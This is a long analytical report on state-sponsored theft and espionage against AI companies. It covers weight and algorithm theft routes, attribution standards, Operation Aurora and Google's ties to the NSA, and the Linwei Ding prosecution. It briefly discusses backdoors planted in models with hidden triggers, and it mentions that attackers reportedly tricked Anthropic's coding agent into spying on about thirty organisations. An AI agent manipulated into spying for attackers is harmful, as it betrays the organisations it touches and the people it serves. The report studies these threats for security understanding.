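# State-Sponsored Attacks on AI Companies and the Companies' Turn to National Security

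## What AI companies hold that rival states want

State-sponsored attacks on AI companies are attempts by governments, or by people working for them, to copy, spy on or damage what those companies have built. This report covers frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which train the most capable general AI models. US intelligence agencies regard China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as the leading threats in cyberspace, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a survey written for the US Congress. Meanwhile, many of the companies have drawn closer to the American defence and intelligence agencies. Possible reasons include revenue, regulation, politics and fear of theft.

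### What there is to take

The most obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which are stored in a file. RAND, an American research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights are valuable because they condense all the computing power, data and research that went into training. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, none of which a thief would pay. To run the model, the thief would also need its architecture (the layout of the network before training), which they might be able to work out from the weights, and computing power, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The maker could not monitor or restrict what the stolen copy did.

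Half a cent pays for only a small job, though. A government that wanted to use a stolen model across its ministries or armed forces would need data centres full of advanced chips, which US export controls aim to keep from China. It would also have only the version it stole, without the people who were already building the next one.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training or running a model cheaper or better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares their value with that of weights. A stolen weight file gives the thief one working model at once, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who obtained the technique before its publication would not have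 gained a model, but could have made every language model they trained afterwards far more usable. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance.

A method is worth much less to someone without chips, data and engineers. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training on roughly a tenth of the computing power, partly because of better methods. But DeepSeek still needed a large stock of chips. It reported $5.6 million for V3's final training run, a figure that left out earlier research, and outside analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Secret methods also lose value, some within weeks, as other researchers discover them.

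Raw training data is a less valuable target. Companies scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, as RAND noted, so a rival can gather similar material without breaking in. A rival cannot easily get the company's own work on the data, such as its filtering and its records of which mixtures trained well. Even a rival that stole all of this would still have to pay the full cost of training.

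AI companies also hold chip designs and product plans that rivals could use. Google, for example, designs its own AI processors. A stolen design could save a competitor years of trial and error, though the competitor would still need a factory able to make the chip, and very few exist. A rival can learn from a product plan what is coming and when, which helps with pricing and timing until the product launches.

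Customer data is of more interest to spies than to engineers. People share contracts, source code and private worries with chatbots, and leading AI systems have 700 million or more weekly users, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). There is a precedent in the 2024 campaign known as Salt Typhoon, in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers compromised telecommunications companies to steal customers' communications, according to the Congressional Research Service. A stolen archive only covers conversations up to the day of the theft, so an intruder who wants to follow a target's later conversations has to keep the access open and stay unnoticed.

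AI companies also hold information about governments, because their staff discuss export rules, military uses and security incidents with officials. A rival state that read this correspondence might learn of a trade restriction before it took effect, or find out which of its intrusions the Americans had noticed. But it would see only what officials had told the company, and a draft policy might change before it was adopted.

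### How it gets out

RAND counted 38 techniques for stealing model weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues counted 44 for stealing methods. Five routes cover most of these techniques, leaving aside burglary and seizure. A real operation usually combines several.

In a network intrusion, the attacker gets in through a software flaw or with a password that an employee gave away, then moves from one machine to the next until they reach the data. They then send the data out of the organisation without permission, which is called exfiltration. Copying model weights is easier to spot than copying a training method, because weight files run to terabytes while a training method may fit in a short message.

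**Insiders.** An insider threat is harm done by someone with legitimate access, such as an employee who copies files before joining a rival, or an agent who took the job to copy them. The insider need not be senior. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of tampering with AI models, junior researchers and engineers work directly with weights, data and training systems, and their actions attract less notice than an executive's.

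AI companies depend on cloud providers, contractors, hardware makers and free software from thousands of outside programmers. An attacker can hide malicious code in a software package and wait for the company to install it. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought even amateurs could do this. Tampering with hardware is much harder, because it takes physical access or a relationship with the manufacturer.

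**Querying the public model.** A rival can send a company's model a great many questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The resulting model only approximates the original, but the rival needs only accounts to build it, not access to the weights.

**Pressure on people.** Foreign intelligence services bribe, blackmail and seduce people for secrets. They also use elicitation, which means drawing a secret out of someone in conversation, for example at a conference, without the person noticing. The 20 experts in the same study ranked human intelligence, which includes recruitment and elicitation, as the most serious threat to algorithmic secrets. The ranking reflects their professional judgement, not a count of actual thefts.

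States differ from other thieves mainly in their resources. RAND's scale for protecting model weights has five security levels, and the highest has to withstand an operation by about a thousand specialists working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

### Copying, spying and disruption

A state may attack an AI company to copy its technology, learn a rival's plans or disrupt the company's work. A state that wants the capability for itself looks for model weights, methods and model outputs. Learning a rival's plans is conventional espionage, and the targets are customer data, product schedules and government correspondence, which are useful even to a state that never trains a model. To disrupt the company's work, an attacker can wipe servers, stop a training run or alter the model itself.

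*AI Integrity* deals with this last possibility. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. For example, an autonomous drone might pass every test and then fail to engage any target carrying the enemy's markings. The paper rates states as the most likely to attempt this, but says the risk of diplomatic consequences and retaliation if they are caught attacking American companies restrains them. Its argument draws on past operations against nuclear programmes and industrial control systems, which show that states sabotage technology but not that any state has tampered with a frontier model.

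An intruder's aim matters for judging the companies' response. A company that loses a training method to a competitor suffers a commercial loss, which it would guard against whoever the thief was. If somebody plants a backdoor in a model that an army uses, most of the harm falls on people outside the company. The access itself rarely shows what the aim was, because an intruder in a company's email may be after a training method, a customer's secrets or a password for later sabotage.

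### Who did it

Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an attack. Investigators begin with the attacker's techniques and malicious software, then trace the infrastructure, such as the servers that controlled the software. They ask who would have wanted this particular target, and check their answer against government intelligence and outside research. According to the Congressional Research Service, they finish by assigning a level of confidence. High confidence means that they see no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means that the evidence is clear and convincing but alternatives remain possible. Low confidence means that the evidence points to one actor but has significant gaps.

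Attackers try to obstruct each step of an investigation, for instance by routing traffic through hijacked computers in a third country. *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* quotes John Carlin, a former US assistant attorney general, as saying that investigators may identify the machine without knowing who controlled it. Even identifying that person does not reveal who sponsored the attack. The hacking of the Democratic National Committee shows how long attribution can take. The FBI first warned the committee in September 2015 about hackers with links to the Russian government. The US government publicly blamed Russia in October 2016, without offering evidence, and published a fuller assessment, with high confidence, in January 2017.

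Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, hold that the US government generally works out who ran a major operation, but that proving it publicly is harder. Outsiders must therefore consider who is making the accusation and on what basis. The Congressional Research Service ranks a court's finding of guilt highest, followed by a grand jury's indictment and then an official statement. Research by security firms ranks lower, and press reports that cite unnamed officials lower still. A victim's own claim counts as conjecture, because victims rarely publish evidence.

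AI cases do not always fit the ranking. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts Anthropic's announcement in November 2025 that state-sponsored attackers had tricked the company's coding agent into spying on about thirty organisations. The label "state-sponsored" was Anthropic's own, but the company published a full report, which gives the claim more weight than a bare accusation, though less than an indictment would have.

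The US Economic Espionage Act punishes people who steal trade secrets intending or knowing that a foreign government will benefit, so a jury can convict without finding that the government asked for the theft. The public record is also incomplete. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

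A state-sponsored attack is one that a government directed or paid for. An attack is "state-linked" if its methods, its targets or the attacker's ownership tie it to a government, but there is no proof that the government ordered it. A Chinese AI company has its own commercial motive to copy an American model, so copying alone does not show that the company is acting for the Chinese state.

International law sets a similar bar. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* is a non-binding restatement by independent experts of the law on cyber operations. Its Rule 17 attributes a private group's act to a state only if the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopted the act as its own. Rule 15 covers acts by the state's own organs and by bodies that domestic law empowers to exercise governmental authority. A state-owned company would therefore need closer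 examination, but ownership alone would not make its acts the state's.

China's National Intelligence Law obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and governments sometimes direct private firms or criminal groups to carry out attacks for them. Both make state involvement easier to arrange and harder to rule out, but neither shows that anyone gave an order in a given case. Canfil (2016) argued in *Honing Cyber Attribution* that the conditions in which a state has probably backed an attack are much narrower than people commonly suppose.

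### National security engagement

National security engagement means a company's dealings with defence and intelligence bodies, and it takes four forms. Companies exchange threat information and warnings with the agencies. They hire former officials and intelligence officers. They sell models and services to the armed forces and intelligence agencies. They also argue for policies on security grounds, such as tighter controls on chip exports.

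AI companies' dealings with governments can have different motives. Sharing threat information helps a company keep intruders out but brings in little money, while sales to governments bring in money whether or not anyone has attacked the company. Hiring a former intelligence officer may both improve a company's defences and help it win contracts. Export controls that slow a rival state also slow the company's foreign competitors.

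The causal claim is that being attacked leads AI companies to see national security as their own interest. On this account, a company that discovers, or comes to believe, that a state is among its attackers concludes that no private security budget can match a state's and turns to its own government for help. Gekker and colleagues come close to this when they write that AI labs face threats from states "that exceed what any single company can address alone". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that companies might not be able to achieve some of the strongest protections, including staff vetting to government standards, without government help.

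The two studies share three authors, so they are not independent. Several of Gekker's co-authors also work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI companies and governments, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from its recommendations. RAND put the paper through independent review for that reason. The argument may well be right, but it only gives companies a reason to work with the state and doesn't show whether any company acted on it.

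The order of events can help show why AI companies turned to national security. If attacks drove the change, a company's engagement with national security agencies should grow after an attack it knew about, and should begin with work that makes theft harder. If revenue drove it, companies with no known intrusion should be just as eager to sell. If regulation or politics drove it, companies might, for instance, move towards the agencies when lawmakers threatened new rules or a new administration took office.

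## 2009–2022: Google is hacked, and technology firms move towards the state and away from it

In mid-December 2009, Google's engineers found intruders in the company's network. The security firm McAfee later named the attack Operation Aurora, after a folder name in the malware. Google was then a search company rather than an AI company in today's sense, but the case is an early test of whether an attack pushes a firm towards its government. Google announced the break-in itself, and journalists, a court case and leaked documents have since revealed part of what followed.

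### How the intruders got in

The most detailed account comes from one unnamed person with knowledge of Google's internal inquiry, who spoke to the New York Times for an April 2010 report carried by the Deccan Herald. The person said that an employee in China clicked on a link in an instant message and landed on a malicious website. According to McAfee, the attackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer. Microsoft had known about the flaw since September 2009 but did not fix it until January 21, 2010.

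The intruders moved from the employee's computer to the computers of a group of software developers at Google's headquarters in California, and through them took control of the repository that held the developers' code. They seem to have known which developers they wanted, and may have looked them up in Google's internal staff directory.

The intruders wanted Gaia, the program that lets people use Gmail and Google's other services with a single sign-in. The theft took less than two days. They copied the source code to servers belonging to Rackspace, a Texan hosting company that knew nothing about it, and the code could not be traced any further. They do not appear to have taken any users' passwords, but someone who can read a program's source code can search it for weaknesses its engineers have missed. Outside specialists also wondered whether the intruders had meant to plant a backdoor in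 Gaia, though they thought this would have been very difficult once Google knew of the theft.

Google's own announcement, *A new approach to China* (2010), was much vaguer. The January 12 blog post by its chief legal officer, David Drummond, described what was stolen only as "intellectual property" and gave more space to email. Drummond wrote that a primary goal of the attackers was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. He said they had reached only two accounts and had seen subject lines and details such as the account's creation date, but not the messages themselves. Google had also found that outsiders were routinely reading the mail of dozens of other activists in China, Europe and the United States. It thought those outsiders had tricked the users or infected their computers without breaching Google.

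Three years later, unnamed current and former US officials said that the intruders had also reached a database of US surveillance targets, The Japan Times (2013) reported. It held years of court orders for access to suspects' email, including classified orders against foreign targets, according to TechCentral.ie's *Aurora hackers may have accessed law enforcement targets*. A Chinese spy service could have used these to learn which of its agents the Americans were watching. The officials did not know how much the intruders had read. If their account is right, Aurora was partly an attack on the US government through a company that held some of the government's secrets.

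Google counted at least twenty other large companies among the targets, in fields from finance to chemicals. Later reports raised the number to more than thirty and named Yahoo, Symantec and the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, but only a few firms, including Adobe and Juniper Networks, confirmed that attackers had targeted them. The break-ins may not all have been part of one operation. Investigators found different malicious software at different firms, and traces of intruders going back more than two years at one Silicon Valley company.

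### Who was behind it

Drummond wrote that the attack originated in China, but Google did not blame the Chinese government at the time (KUNC, 2010). China denied involvement.

Google gathered some of the evidence itself by pursuing the intruders. *Google's secret NSA alliance* (Harris, 2014), an excerpt from Harris's book on the military and the internet, describes how the company traced its stolen data to a server in Taiwan. A former senior intelligence official told Harris that Google then broke into the server. Harris argues that this was lawful because Google only looked, and that removing or deleting data would have been illegal.

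Other investigators traced the attacks to computers at two Chinese campuses, Lanxiang Vocational School and Shanghai Jiaotong University. Human Rights Watch (2010) mentioned reports that Lanxiang was close to the armed forces. Both schools denied involvement, and the investigators accepted that the attackers might have used the campus computers to hide their location.

In late 2010 WikiLeaks released a cable in which an American diplomat in Beijing passed on a contact's claim that the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership body, had coordinated the attack. Some news outlets took this as confirmation. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations rightly objected that "confirm" was too strong, since the cable relied on a single uncorroborated source. Senior US officials who followed China closely told reporters they could not be certain that the government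 was responsible.

Harris goes further, writing that government analysts eventually concluded that a unit of the People's Liberation Army had directed the intrusion. That would make it state-sponsored, but the analysts' evidence was classified and Harris's sources are mostly anonymous. Such evidence is weak by the Congressional Research Service's ranking, so "state-linked" is the safer description.

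The US government was slow to accuse China publicly. Harris reports that Google had shared its findings with the authorities, but officials were not sure the evidence was indisputable and thought relations with China were too fragile for a public quarrel. After Google made its findings public, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton asked China for an explanation that night. Her deputy, James Steinberg, told Harris that Google's announcement let the administration raise the subject without exposing classified sources.

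### What Google did next

Google first strengthened its own defences. It made encryption between Gmail users' computers and its servers the default, where users had previously had to switch it on, and tightened security at its data centres. Over the following years, it rebuilt its internal network so that computers were no longer trusted merely because they were inside the office. That trust had let the intruders move from one machine to the next.

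Google also stopped offering censored search in China. Since January 2006 its Chinese site, Google.cn, had left out results the government banned. In January 2010 Drummond announced that Google would stop censoring the site, even if that meant closing it and perhaps the company's Chinese offices. In talks with Google, the government insisted that self-censorship was a legal requirement, and on March 22 Google began redirecting users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. It kept its research staff in mainland China and planned to keep a sales team there, according to Google's March update to *A new approach to China* (2010).

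The hacking was only part of the reason. Drummond also cited the surveillance of activists and a year of tightening limits on speech, during which China had blocked YouTube, Facebook and other sites. Google may well have already been looking for a way out of the censorship arrangement. But Harris estimates that the decision risked billions of dollars in potential revenue, so it is hard to explain by a desire for profit.

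### Asking the NSA for help

Google also turned to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect the US government's own systems. According to *Google to enlist NSA to help it ward off cyberattacks* (Nakashima, 2010), a Washington Post report based on unnamed sources, Google sought the agency's help shortly after the attack, and the two were still negotiating an agreement. Under its terms, the NSA would examine Google's hardware and software for weaknesses and help the company judge how capable the attackers were. Google could share samples of the malicious code. The sources insisted that the NSA would not see users' searches or emails. Google and the agency both declined to comment.

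Harris describes the arrangement as a cooperative research and development agreement, a type of contract Congress created in 1980 to help companies and government agencies develop technology together. The company receives no payment, but the government can cover research costs, and the company gets the patent rights to whatever the two build. The NSA's general counsel began drafting the agreement on the day of Google's announcement.

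The two accounts differ on what Google gave in return. Nakashima's sources said the company would hand over no proprietary data, while Harris's sources said it agreed to provide information about traffic on its networks in exchange for intelligence about foreign hackers. Both sets of sources said the deal did not allow the agency to read users' mail. Harris adds that soon after the attack, the government gave Google's co-founder Sergey Brin a temporary security clearance so that he could attend a classified briefing on it.

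If these reports are accurate, they support the claim that being attacked brings a company to the state. Google went to the NSA within weeks, asked for help with defence, and stood to earn nothing from the agreement itself. But the agency had already begun to build a relationship with the industry. It had been giving chief executives one-day clearances for threat briefings since 2008, and other Silicon Valley companies had quietly sought its advice for years. One official said the briefings were meant to scare the executives, so a company's sense of the threat could come partly from the agency that offered to help.

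### What the courts could establish

On the day Nakashima's report appeared, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for any agreement between Google and the NSA on cybersecurity. It also asked for their communications about Gmail, including any about Google's earlier failure to encrypt it by default.

The NSA would neither confirm nor deny that any such records existed, a reply that lawyers call a Glomar response. EPIC sued in September 2010, lost in the district court the next year and appealed.

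In May 2012, the appeal court ruled for the NSA in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency*. Judge Brown (2012), writing for the court, relied on a law that protects information about the NSA's activities from disclosure. She held that these activities include the agency's relationships with private companies, whichever side began them, so even an unsolicited message from Google would stay secret. She added that companies might hesitate to approach the agency if a records request could expose them.

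EPIC argued that the press had reported the cooperation widely and that a former NSA director had acknowledged it. Brown answered that the agency had never officially acknowledged it, and that neither newspapers nor a retired director could waive its right to secrecy. The court ruled only on what the NSA may conceal and did not require it to search its files, so the case did not establish whether the agency had signed anything with Google.

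A later request on a different matter had more success. *Emails Reveal Close Google Relationship with NSA* (Leopold, 2014) published messages from 2012 between the agency's director, General Keith Alexander, and two Google executives, Brin and Eric Schmidt. Alexander thanked Brin for the work of three Google staff in the Enduring Security Framework, a programme that senior officials and 18 chief executives had set up in 2009 to deal with shared security problems. He also invited Schmidt to a classified briefing on threats to mobile devices, but Schmidt could not attend. The emails show that Google and the NSA were working together two years after Aurora, but not what they had agreed in 2010.

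### The same agency taps the cables

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked a large collection of the agency's documents. That October the Washington Post reported, based on the documents, that the NSA had secretly broken into the main links between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's. The agency ran the operation, called MUSCULAR, with its British counterpart GCHQ, according to DW's *NSA 'hacked Google, Yahoo data'* (2013).

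Google copies its users' data between data centres around the world so that services stay fast and survive a failure. The encryption it had introduced after Aurora protected messages travelling from a user's computer to Google, but much of the data inside the company's private network travelled unencrypted, and anyone who tapped the fibre-optic cables could read it.

The British let the NSA use 100,000 search terms to pick out material from the flow. The Washington Post's *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013) reported that this was more than twice the number used in PRISM, the programme that legally required companies to hand over data. Location also mattered legally, because in 2011 a judge of the US surveillance court had ruled that similar but much smaller-scale collection from cables on American soil was unlawful.

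Democracy Now!'s *NSA Secretly Breaking Into Google, Yahoo Data Links* (2013) reported that Drummond, who had announced the Chinese attack, said Google was "outraged" at how far its own government had gone. Google was already encrypting the traffic between its data centres and had sped up that work after the first Snowden stories that summer. Yahoo promised to encrypt the traffic between its own centres too. In December Microsoft's general counsel, Brad Smith, wrote that government snooping might now count as an "advanced persistent threat". Harris notes that American officials often used that term to mean Chinese state hackers.

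Nate Cardozo, a lawyer at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Leopold that one agency could not credibly protect Google from China while tapping the company's cables. His objection is hard to answer because an agency that learns of a weakness in a company's systems has to choose between reporting it and using it, and the company cannot see which it has chosen. Yet Google kept talking to the government. A spokesperson told Leopold in 2014 that the company "always" consulted experts on cyberattacks, including those in the US government.

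### 2018: staff and firms set limits

Google's next dispute over government work started among its own employees. The company had taken a contract to help with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. After the work became widely known in early 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to leave "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

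This dispute began because employees objected to what the armed forces might do with their work, not because of a foreign attack or NSA surveillance. Google gave up revenue to keep those employees. The Pentagon found other contractors, and Google's principles still allowed the company to work with the military on cybersecurity. The larger defence contracts that AI companies took in 2024 and 2025 were for the kind of work that Google's staff had opposed.

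In April 2018, during the Maven dispute, 34 technology companies, led by Microsoft and including Facebook, Cisco and Oracle, signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. They promised to protect customers everywhere and not to help any government, including their own, launch cyberattacks on innocent citizens and businesses. The year before, the WannaCry attack had used a hacking tool leaked from the NSA to cripple computers around the world, including those of British hospitals. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

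The accord has since grown to more than 150 signatories. The original 34 did not include Google, Apple, Amazon or any Chinese or Russian company. The accord has no penalties for signatories that break their promise, and it leaves firms free to sell to armed forces or share threat information with intelligence agencies.

### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute trade secret theft and other economic espionage for China's benefit. In principle, it offered companies a form of protection they could not provide themselves, because only the state can arrest suspects.

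Its clearest success was a case involving jet engines, in which a jury in November 2021 convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal aviation secrets from companies including GE Aviation. Because Xu was himself an intelligence officer, nobody had to infer the state's involvement from who stood to benefit.

Many other cases had little to do with spying. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases in December 2021 and found that only about a quarter included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of defendants had been convicted by then, though many cases were still open. Prosecutors often charged academics with concealing from American grant-makers that they had Chinese funding or jobs. A judge acquitted one of them, the engineer Anming Hu, in September 2021, after his first trial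 ended without a verdict. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of false statements and tax offences connected with his work for a Chinese university.

The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge of national security cases, said he had found no racial bias in its decisions. But he accepted that grouping cases under China's name had fed a perception of bias and discouraged scientists from working in the United States. The department continued to prosecute espionage under a broader strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea.

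Technology companies hire many researchers born in China, so a policy that drives them away deprives the companies of talent even as it protects their secrets. Aurora had shown that an attack could lead a company to turn to the government within weeks. The tapped cables, and later the prosecutions, gave companies and their staff reasons to keep their distance from the government, although Google kept sharing threat information with it throughout.

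## 2022–2024: The first known thefts and intrusions at AI companies

On May 21, 2022, three months after the Justice Department ended the China Initiative, Google software engineer Linwei Ding began copying confidential files about the company's AI data centres to his personal account. Google took 19 months to find out. His case became public in 2024, as did three others: an intruder had read an internal discussion forum at OpenAI, Russian hackers had stolen Microsoft executives' emails, and a group that OpenAI suspected of working from China had tried to infect OpenAI employees' computers. Ding's case is the best documented because it is the only one that has reached a court.

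### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 to write software for its graphics processing units (GPUs), chips used to train AI models. The job gave him access to the documents he later took. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied data from Google's files into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Google monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network but did not notice these uploads at the time, presumably because its monitoring was better at detecting Google's own files than PDFs of notes.

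Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, or an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The trade secrets among them described the AI chips Google designs for itself, its GPU systems, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The seven categories of trade secrets in the charges did not include model weights, so a competitor could have used the material to build a better data centre but would still have had to train its own models.

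Less than a month after the first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up, Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, offered to make Ding chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock. Ding spent the following winter in China, where he helped Rongshu raise money. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to develop software for managing clusters of AI chips. In November he pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing at a conference run by MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator. He also sent colleagues a document claiming experience with Google's computing platform, which they would "just need to replicate and upgrade". He did not tell Google about either company.

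Google caught Ding through a second set of uploads, made from China on December 2, 2023. When an investigator asked about them, he said he had wanted evidence of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He then booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7 and resigned. On December 29 Google learned of his pitch to the investors, cut off his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door on three days when he was in China.

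The FBI searched Ding's home on January 6, the day before the flight. Google had "quickly referred the case to law enforcement", a spokesman said in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. When prosecutors announced the charges in March 2024, the head of the FBI's San Francisco office said an existing relationship with a company helped the bureau move faster, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*. An FBI official has an interest in saying so, but Google did need the help, because it could lock Ding's laptop remotely but had no power to search his home or read his private accounts.

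### Theft and espionage in US law

The first indictment charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 prosecutors replaced it with an indictment charging him with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

The Economic Espionage Act defines both offences. Theft of trade secrets, under section 1832, requires proof that the thief intended to economically benefit someone other than the owner, and carries up to ten years in prison for each count. Economic espionage, under section 1831, instead requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls, and carries up to fifteen years.

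Ding's lawyers asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no government had sponsored the theft. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reported that he refused. Chhabria held that the law requires neither a government sponsor nor proof that the thief handed anything over, and that the benefit to a foreign government could be reputational, strategic or tactical. But he warned prosecutors that they would have to prove Ding intended to benefit the Chinese state, and that an intent to help China's economy or himself would not be enough. He let the charges go ahead largely because of a Zhisuan memo about selling its services to public universities and city governments.

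At the trial in January 2026, prosecutors showed that Ding had cited Beijing's AI policies to investors and applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai. His lawyer countered that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The jury took three hours to convict him on all fourteen counts. The FBI called this the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

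On August 20 Chhabria overturned the seven espionage convictions, mainly because the evidence that Ding wanted to work with state bodies dated from September to December 2023, after the thefts, which took place between May 2022 and April 2023. Prosecutors pointed out that Ding had downloaded the files to his own laptop that December, but Chhabria had told them at a hearing in June that they never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

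The judge had already found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quoted the August order, in which the judge saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. He wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

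The order also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof that he was stealing for a state. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese espionage, told The Wire China that Ding had gone on "a marketing spree" and behaved more blatantly than others.

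The theft convictions stood. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reported that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too light. Miller gives the fine as $2,500, but NDTV Profit gives it as $25,000.

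The Justice Department has appealed the acquittal on the espionage counts, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding has appealed his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. If the government wins, the appeals court can restore the jury's verdict without a new trial.

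On October 19 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related firms. It used a 2023 law against trade-secret theft that the United States had applied only once before and never to Chinese entities, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). The department accused Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in or benefiting from the theft, but this does not prove that a state was involved. According to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026), MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, although the indictment describes an agreement that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7 per cent of the company in return for capital. China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. A week after the sanctions, the ministry proposed rules for punishing foreign entities that take Chinese trade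 secrets.

### The OpenAI forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The public learned of it in July 2024 from Cade Metz's New York Times article *A Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*, which relied on two unnamed people familiar with the incident. They said the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI has not explained how the hacker got in or which discussions they read, so outsiders cannot tell whether the hacker took valuable training methods.

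OpenAI's executives told the staff about the breach at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board, but they did not tell the public or the FBI. According to Metz's sources, the executives saw no need to announce it because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the breach a threat to national security. They may have been right, but the FBI was better placed than OpenAI to judge whether a government was involved, because it can compare an intrusion with others it has seen and with classified intelligence.

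Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, thought the company took foreign spies too lightly. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written a memo in 2023 calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or important algorithmic secrets. He said he sent the memo to members of the board after a major security incident some weeks later. According to Aschenbrenner, this angered the company's leaders, and the personnel department told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage.

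OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for leaking. He said he had shared a document about preparing for advanced AI with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company had told him the security memo was why it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning. Soon afterwards he published a long essay arguing that AI companies need the state's protection.

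OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois told the New York Times that the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns and that they had not led to his departure. She disputed his description of the company's security, including the forum breach, which she said OpenAI had dealt with and reported to the board before he joined.

No public document establishes why OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner. He and the company may have been talking about different incidents, because if the forum breach happened before he joined, it cannot be the one that followed his memo. Either way, OpenAI knew in the spring of 2023 that someone had broken in, and it did not go to the government. It believed the hacker was acting alone, so its decision is weak evidence of how it would have responded to an attack by a state.

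### Russian intelligence in Microsoft's email

Microsoft trains AI models, and in 2023 it was also OpenAI's largest investor and its cloud provider. Late that November, hackers began trying common passwords on Microsoft accounts, making only a few attempts on each to avoid attention. This technique, called password spraying, worked on an old test account that required only a password. The hackers used that account to take over an old test application with broad permissions in Microsoft's corporate network. They then created malicious applications and gave them access to employees' mailboxes.

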